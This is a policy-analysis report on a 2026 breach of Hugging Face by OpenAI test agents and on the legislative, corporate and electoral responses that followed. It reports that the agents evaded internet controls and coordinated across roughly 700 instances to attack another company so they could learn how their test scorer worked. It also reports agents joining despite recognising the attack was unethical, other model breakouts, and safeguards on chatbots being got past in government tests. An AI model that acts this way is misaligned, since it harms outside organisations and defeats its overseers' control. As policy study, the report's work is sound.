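OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. Both models had fewer safeguards than the versions OpenAI offers to customers.

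OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but usually joined anyway, though OpenAI found some that refused.

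The known harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with public models and datasets. The company reported the breach to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible. After OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

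Under Birkland's definition, the public and policymakers must learn of a focusing event at virtually the same time. They did in this case, because OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. But the news came out in stages. The first announcement described an unknown attacker. On 5 August, OpenAI revealed at a security conference how the agents had worked together, and the number of agents became widely known only on 26 August, when Congress was in recess. This staggered release probably weakened the effect on legislators.

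Nearly all the information also came from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the company asked the outside researchers to look only at the days around the attack. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the president appointed the inquiry. OpenAI did publish embarrassing facts, including that its staff had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

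Other incidents soon made it harder to treat the breach as one company's mistake:

- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April.
- By 6 August: an incident involving Meta had become public.
- By 11 September: Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.
- 20 September: an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

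Incidents in 2026 also involved Google and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

### Responses before the election

The table lists the main American responses up to 2 November, including those of the companies.

| Date | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Proposed |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed |
| 18 August | OpenAI's announcement of a pause in some training | Voluntary |
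| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed |
| By 10 September | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding |
| 10 September | News of Senate talks on an AI safety bill | Proposed |
| 10 September | News of Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | Investigative |
| By 25 September | OpenAI's second pause | Voluntary |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee hearing | Investigative |
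| 30 September | Confirmation of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Investigative |

The only binding measures came from California, and they owe little to the breach. Legislators introduced both bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in February 2025, 17 months earlier. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. AB 1405 also bars unregistered auditors from selling certain audits. Most of these duties fall on the agency and the auditors, and neither law requires developers to be able to shut a model down. The breach may have made the bills easier to pass or sign, but their subject and approach come from the earlier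 debate about independent assessment.

Several other responses also had different origins. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating a safety bill. People familiar with the talks said the main reason was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. This fits Jones and Baumgartner's friction model, in which a weak signal can trigger action if earlier signals have built up pressure. A simpler explanation is that Congress had just returned from its summer recess. The talks had not produced a law by the election.

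The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

The breach influenced the Stop Rogue AI Act more directly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for using AI agents securely, including tamper-proof records of what agents do. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). The bill mainly concerns organisations that use agents, whereas the July breach began at a company developing them.

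Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach and held a hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who testified, said that existing negligence and product liability laws might apply. He told Tech Policy Press that he expected confusing court decisions under those laws and would prefer a clearer statute. He also urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if nobody proves it was careless.

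The courts could act before Congress does. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order forbidding the company and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. The order would be legally binding, but only on OpenAI, which called the suit "completely without merit".

Outside the United States, the European Union requested information and Australia held hearings. The EU was better placed than the US government to follow up its questions, because the European Commission could by then fine developers under the AI Act. Like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1979, it could act without a new law.

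### The FRONTIER Act

The two main bills in Congress appeared only two days after OpenAI's admission because their sponsors had started work earlier. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft of a much longer bill, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which also covered cybersecurity, research and the workforce. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act kept the parts on frontier models.

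The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the FRONTIER Act came from seven weeks of work rather than panic, and that AI oversight had far fewer sceptics after the breach than the week before. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the breach in support of the bill in a press release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The breach therefore helped make the case for the bill, but most of the text would probably have been the same without it.

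As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model it releases. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.
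- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must publish and follow a safety framework. An outside auditor must check its compliance every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire an organisation licensed by the government to judge whether its precautions are good enough. This organisation must report at least every six months.

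The July breach would probably count as a critical safety incident, because the bill's definition includes losing control of a model. The bill covers models that a company uses only internally and, unlike California's SB 53, counts a loss of control even if it causes no death or injury. A 72-hour deadline would not have sped up OpenAI's July admission, since the company went public within about a day. The regular outside assessments might have helped more if the assessors had noticed in May or June that agents were already escaping their restrictions.

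The commerce secretary could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the July breach probably would not have justified such an order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), each violation of an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, but the government would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one.

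Another blog post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill for relying heavily on a new under secretary of commerce while creating the office in a single line of its definitions. This matters because the office would have to write the rules and license the assessors. If a later administration neglected it, much of the law would have little effect, as happened with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

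### The Kill Switch Act and the testing exclusion

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

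Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the bill lists four kinds:

- a system resists a lawful instruction to shut down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
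- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the system. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

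Under the bill, an event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began inside a test, so the bill might not apply to it. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the evaluation. The government could reply that the test ended, for legal purposes, once they entered another company's network. The bill's definition of red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment" supports the government, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could reasonably decide either way.

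A second gap is that the act covers companies that offer "such technology" to others and earn money from it, while OpenAI used the main model in the breach only internally. OpenAI might still fall under the act because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but it might not if the internal model had acted alone.

The draft bill is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which helps explain the gaps. An exemption for testing made sense then, because companies deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and having to report every result as an emergency would discourage them from looking for it. Like the efficacy rule of 1962 and the baggage screening of 2001, the proposal does not quite fit the crisis. Because it is still a bill, Congress could fix the exclusion by adding a sentence to cover tests that affect outside systems.

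A shutdown order would have done little in July because OpenAI did not discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. The outside assessments in the FRONTIER Act address the problem of late discovery more directly, although assessors might have missed the warning signs too.

The sponsors' second reason for the bill was that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). If this description is accurate, the federal government already has some power to stop a dangerous model. But an export law is a poor substitute for a licensing statute because it is meant to control what leaves the country and gives companies no standing duty to test models or report incidents.

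### Pauses and the White House Accord

The companies restricted their own work more than the government did. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some risky training for several weeks. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

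These pauses cost the companies money, and OpenAI acknowledged significant delays to its research. But OpenAI decided when to start each pause and what would end it. On 3 September, less than a week after resuming its largest run, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. By contrast, after Three Mile Island the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months, and the utilities could not end the moratorium.

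Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord adds to the voluntary scheme he ordered in June. In August the White House shared an outline of that scheme with a few companies but not with the public, and LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release.

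The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Four years later, the main American trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join. At first it had no outside inspections or real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Companies with poor records could join and benefit from its good name without changing much.

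INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, did better with the NRC's backing. The accord falls somewhere between INPO and the early Responsible Care programme. Its outside auditors are an improvement on that programme, but no federal regulator can shut down a company for ignoring them. AI companies also compete more directly than the electric utilities of 1979 did, so each has more to lose by slowing down alone. The accord could still be useful if it gives Congress a tested auditing method that a later law could make compulsory.

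### Public opinion

Most Americans supported regulation before the breach. In spring 2025, Gallup asked adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Mentioning data security may have increased support, but the margin is too large for this to explain much of it.

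Lieu and Moran cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to keep a guaranteed ability to shut down their systems. They did not publish the exact question with the figure. The institute campaigns for regulation, and few people would oppose a shutdown requirement if nobody mentioned its drawbacks. The sponsors called the poll recent on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, so most respondents probably answered before learning of it.

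The 86 percent figure therefore cannot show that the breach changed opinion. Pollsters would have had to ask the same question before and after the breach, as in the *New York Times*–CBS polls on nuclear plants. Support for AI rules was already at about 80 percent, so the breach could hardly have raised it much. The breach could have made people care more about the issue, which would matter more to a legislator, but a poll of approval alone doesn't measure that.

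### Why Congress passed no law

Congress felt little pressure, probably mainly because the July breach had no visible human victims. The only known victims were companies, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly excused OpenAI. No victim's parent could testify, as Megan Garcia had in California, and legislators had little reason to fear that voters would blame them for waiting. Three Mile Island had no visible human victims either, but the NRC could write rules in response without Congress.

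Hugging Face's experience did not clearly support stricter limits. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The staff instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, but others could cite the episode to argue that defenders need powerful models with fewer restrictions.

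At Hawley's hearing, the Democrat Gary Peters warned that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage to China, and the Republican Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The concern about China is a serious objection to a long, one-sided halt in development, but a much weaker one to the bills before Congress, since reporting an incident or hiring an auditor would slow a large company very little.

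Trump's position was a bigger obstacle. In September he dismissed calls for guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he later promised never to "stifle" the technology. His officials also urged other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach. Republicans controlled both chambers, and their leaders had little reason to hold a vote on a bill he might veto. But no bill came close enough to passing to show whether he would. President Bush was prepared to sign a bill on federal airport screeners in 2001 even though he opposed the idea, and Trump had accepted voluntary vetting after Claude Mythos Preview. A more popular bill or a worse incident might have changed his position.

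The dispute over state law divided even people who wanted federal rules, and the breach gave neither side a reason to compromise. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling forbids them to. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state rules for three years, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* notes that this drew substantial criticism. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ceiling to new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois had been working on exactly these duties, so some supporters of regulation could reasonably fear that a federal law would stop states from going further. But developers had less reason to support a federal law that still left them with fifty sets of state rules.

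Congress also had little time to act. Only 104 days passed between OpenAI's admission and 2 November, and the summer recess and the campaign took up many of them. Lieu said on 6 August that he wanted his bill passed that year because of the continuing hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)), but it was still in committee at the election. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the other bill after its referral to two committees on 23 July. The drug law of 1938 and the Oil Pollution Act both took much longer than 104 days, so this was too short a time to conclude that the breach would not lead to a law. Congress acted faster after the thalidomide story in 1962, but Kefauver's bill was already well advanced by then.

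## The November 2026 election and what changed in Congress

The July breach led to no federal law on frontier AI while Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. On 3 November 2026 voters gave both chambers to the Democrats. Congress had several of the same bills before it before and after the election, so changes in those bills help separate the effect of the new party control from that of the breach. The comparison is imperfect because the breach may have had delayed effects and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia broke days before the election.

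### The result

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' lead on 1 December at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Three House races, one in Minnesota and two in Louisiana, were still open but could not affect control of the chamber. Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans, the most flipped since 1958 according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

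Democrats won at least 259 House seats in 2026, slightly more than the 257 they won in 2008 (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). The House majority elected in 2008 passed the Dodd–Frank Act, but Democrats had also won the presidency that year.

### What voters meant

In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In an October NBC News poll, only 3 percent considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. The results are compatible because a voter can have several major concerns but only one most important issue.

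The exit poll combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. It therefore cannot show how many of the 56 percent were thinking of electricity bills, lost jobs or systems that escape human control. Other evidence suggests that voters were mostly concerned about data centres. Local ballots included 41 measures on data centres, most of them bans, pauses or zoning limits, and opponents of data centres won at least 39. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes higher electricity prices as voters' main worry about data centres.

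In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centres in their community, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. When asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent of respondents cited environmental damage, the most common reason. Another 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 percent utility costs. The researchers did not list job losses among the reasons, but a question about local data centres would probably miss many worries about AI itself.

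Distrust of AI may still have contributed to the opposition, and some people may have used a vote on a data centre to express their view of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre nearby.

There is little evidence that the July breach moved votes. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to President Trump. CBS News (2026) found majorities against his tariffs and the war with Iran. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, so Democrats had reason to expect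 gains even without an AI incident.

Even opposition to data centres had an uncertain effect on the result. In the August survey, people who opposed them were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But most Republicans who opposed data centres still voted Republican, and Democrats who featured the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, which left voters little to choose between.

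The Democrats would probably have won without the breach. This makes 2026 easier to interpret than 2008, when the financial panic may have increased the majority that later regulated the banks. It also means the new majority has no clear mandate from voters on frontier models. The outgoing Senate acted first on costs. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill, introduced in September, that includes protections for electricity customers against the cost of data centres.

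### The redrafted FRONTIER Act

The clearest change after the election was to the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the bill, which covers safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports, in July. The original version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the bill as introduced would have left states free to protect minors, set rules for businesses that use AI and decide what their agencies buy.

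On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version that turns this ceiling into a federal floor, so the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. The July bill gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If the new version keeps that deadline, it would presumably replace California's usual 15 days, but California could keep its 24-hour deadline for incidents that threaten lives.

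A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. A state might demand faster reports of fewer kinds of incident, and somebody would have to decide whether that was "more protective". Trahan had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it was unclear who would decide.

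Other changes, reported by Politico and summarised by Lau and colleagues, would broaden the duty to report safety incidents. Companies would also face disclosure rules and audits if they used AI systems to build better ones largely without people (recursive self-improvement). Trahan may advance the bill without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes.

The change in party control of the House is the best explanation for the move from ceiling to floor. The breach had provided no new information about whether states should regulate AI, and critics had already objected to the ceiling in June, when Trahan needed Republican leaders to allow a vote. From January, her own party will decide which bills get a vote in the House. The additions on self-improvement are harder to attribute to the election, because the subject had attracted attention in September after Jacob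 Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

The redrafting may make the bill stricter but less likely to become law. Technology companies want a single national standard. Their trade association, CCIA, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. That figure depends on CCIA's assumptions, but the complaint about conflicting state rules is reasonable, especially for small companies. It could become more pressing because Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, so more states may want to go beyond a federal floor.

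The dispute is not strictly partisan. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposes a broad federal override. At a debate on 1 December he criticised a proposal to restrict state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. This could give companies something close to one standard, but they would have to accept the strictest rules.

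### Bills in the lame-duck session

The newly elected Congress does not meet until 3 January 2027. Until then, the outgoing members hold a "lame-duck" session, in which Republicans still control both chambers. Any bill they have not passed by the end of that session expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

AI legislation had poor prospects before the election. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on bills from Senators Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut".

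Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act during the lame-duck session, arguing on 9 November that this "common sense idea" did not need to wait. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in committee and still excluded incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover another breach like July's. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a federal floor.

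Unlike either of the main July bills, the American AI Security Act would require a government review before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful new model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. They would have to do so again before releasing a substantially modified version.

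The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. The 1938 drug law allowed similar automatic approval until Congress ended the practice in 1962.

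Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September, so turnover in Congress did not produce it, even though it appeared a week after the election. It is a compulsory version of the voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June after Claude Mythos Preview. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good argument for involving the government in weapons tests, but the agency might also lack the capacity to review every major model in 60 days.

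Other proposals are more closely connected to the breach. A bill by Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, and another by Trahan, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would require companies to report any loss of control over an agent. The breach seems to have given members of both parties a more specific problem to address, while the election has had more influence on whose solution gets a vote.

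The election also brought in people with their own proposals. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and create an independent safety agency. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in September, and a pause in advanced development until a federal agency was in place.

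### Hearings and incident response

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, who co-wrote the Kill Switch Act. The caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened when an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises one, and to advise Congress.

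This could help with a weakness in the response to the July breach, which relied on OpenAI for nearly all its information. But a caucus is an informal group that cannot compel a company to answer, and its industry contacts may share only what suits them. Committees, which Democrats will run from January, can issue subpoenas.

Democrats have not agreed which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers. He lost the party's leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. These disputes could delay legislation, as a dispute over which agency should regulate advertising delayed the drug bill in 1936.

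One planned hearing concerns covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the tests. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that the chatbots' safeguards worked at first, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older model months earlier and that newer ones were safer.

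The tests harmed nobody and are closer to an indicator than a focusing event. They matter to Congress mainly because they came from its own investigators rather than from an AI company. Hassan promised that the Senate's homeland security committee would hold one of its first hearings in the new Congress on AI threats and prioritize legislation. Turnover made that promise credible by putting her party in charge of the committee.

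### The Nvidia scandal and chip exports

The bills closest to passing after the election concerned the sale of AI chips to China, and a scandal had given them momentum. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer based in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members.

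Huang testified on 1 December that he had never believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had obeyed the law, but he conceded that some of its chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Congress did not have to draft a response from scratch. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. This time, leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed on 3 December to include three bills:

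- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar products to China for at least 18 months. A version that circulated in November would have made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and press allies to do the same. Negotiators softened it so that companies could service restricted machines with American permission.

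By 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The bill looked likely to pass, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The chip bills had three advantages over the bills on frontier models. They could be included in a package that Congress was almost certain to pass, the scandal had weakened their most effective opponent, and a veto was less likely because Trump had repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. Democrats would not take over until January, but the coming change may have helped. The Business Times argues that it gave Republican leaders an incentive to settle the terms first.

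The Commerce Department moved faster than Congress by using powers it already had. Its rule, which took effect on 19 November, 21 days after the first report of the scandal, tightened controls on chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is so detailed that officials probably began work on it before the scandal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule also formally repealed a Biden-era rule that the administration had said it would not enforce. The old rule included export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

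None of these measures would regulate how an American company tests a frontier model or when it releases one. Like the laws passed after September 11, they direct most of their new restrictions at a foreign threat. The Nvidia case therefore suggests that a scandal can revive a ready-made proposal, but it is weaker evidence that Congress is willing to limit American AI developers.

### Votes and the electoral calendar

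Democrats can pass a bill in the new House without any Republican votes, but they need Republican votes at every later step where the Senate or the president can block it. The table shows how many they need at each step if every member votes and all Democrats agree.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
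| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators seems possible, since Hawley and Kennedy have written AI bills of their own. Overriding a veto would be much harder. During the campaign Trump threatened to "veto everything" that a Democratic Congress sent him, but he later suggested that he could cooperate on healthcare. In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, Sanders tells McQue (2026) that he thinks Trump could be persuaded on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day". Trump ordered voluntary vetting in June after revoking Biden's reporting rules, which gives Sanders's view some support but does not show that Trump would accept compulsory rules.

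The next federal general election is on 7 November 2028. The new Congress will take office on 3 January 2029 and the new president on 20 January. Until then, deaths, resignations or changes of party could still shift control, as Senator Jeffords's change of party did in 2001. But Republicans would need a net gain of six Senate seats to reach a 50–50 split, in which the Republican vice president could break ties in their favour.

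Any federal law on frontier AI enacted between January 2027 and January 2029 will therefore almost certainly come from a Democratic Congress. It will also need either Trump's acceptance or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Two years is long enough to respond to a new incident, at least if the incident comes early. The Dodd–Frank Act became law 674 days after Lehman Brothers failed.

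## Whether a more serious AI incident would bring binding limits

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have several bills on frontier AI to choose from, but Congress has so far been slow to vote on such bills. Two months after the July breach, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Many people who work on AI policy expect a worse incident to change this. Others doubt that one would come in time, or that governments would draw the right lesson from it.

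### The case for preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British research institute Chatham House in March 2026, argue that a crisis may be the only route to rapid progress on binding international rules. The United States wants to shield its AI companies from regulation, and China cannot accept inspections that would open its companies' models to outsiders. Each hopes to gain an advantage the other could not match. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they think governments should prepare for one.

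Besides the 2008 financial crisis, they examine the WannaCry attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted British hospitals and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Britain improved its arrangements for cyber emergencies, but little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 was far more destructive, yet countries disagreed about its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines.

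Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it harms the major powers equally, has a clear cause, and occurs in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. They recommend drafting treaties in advance. For example, an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries agreed to the phase-down in 2016. They also want governments to give their AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, define the conditions that would trigger those powers, and develop ways to shut models down quickly.

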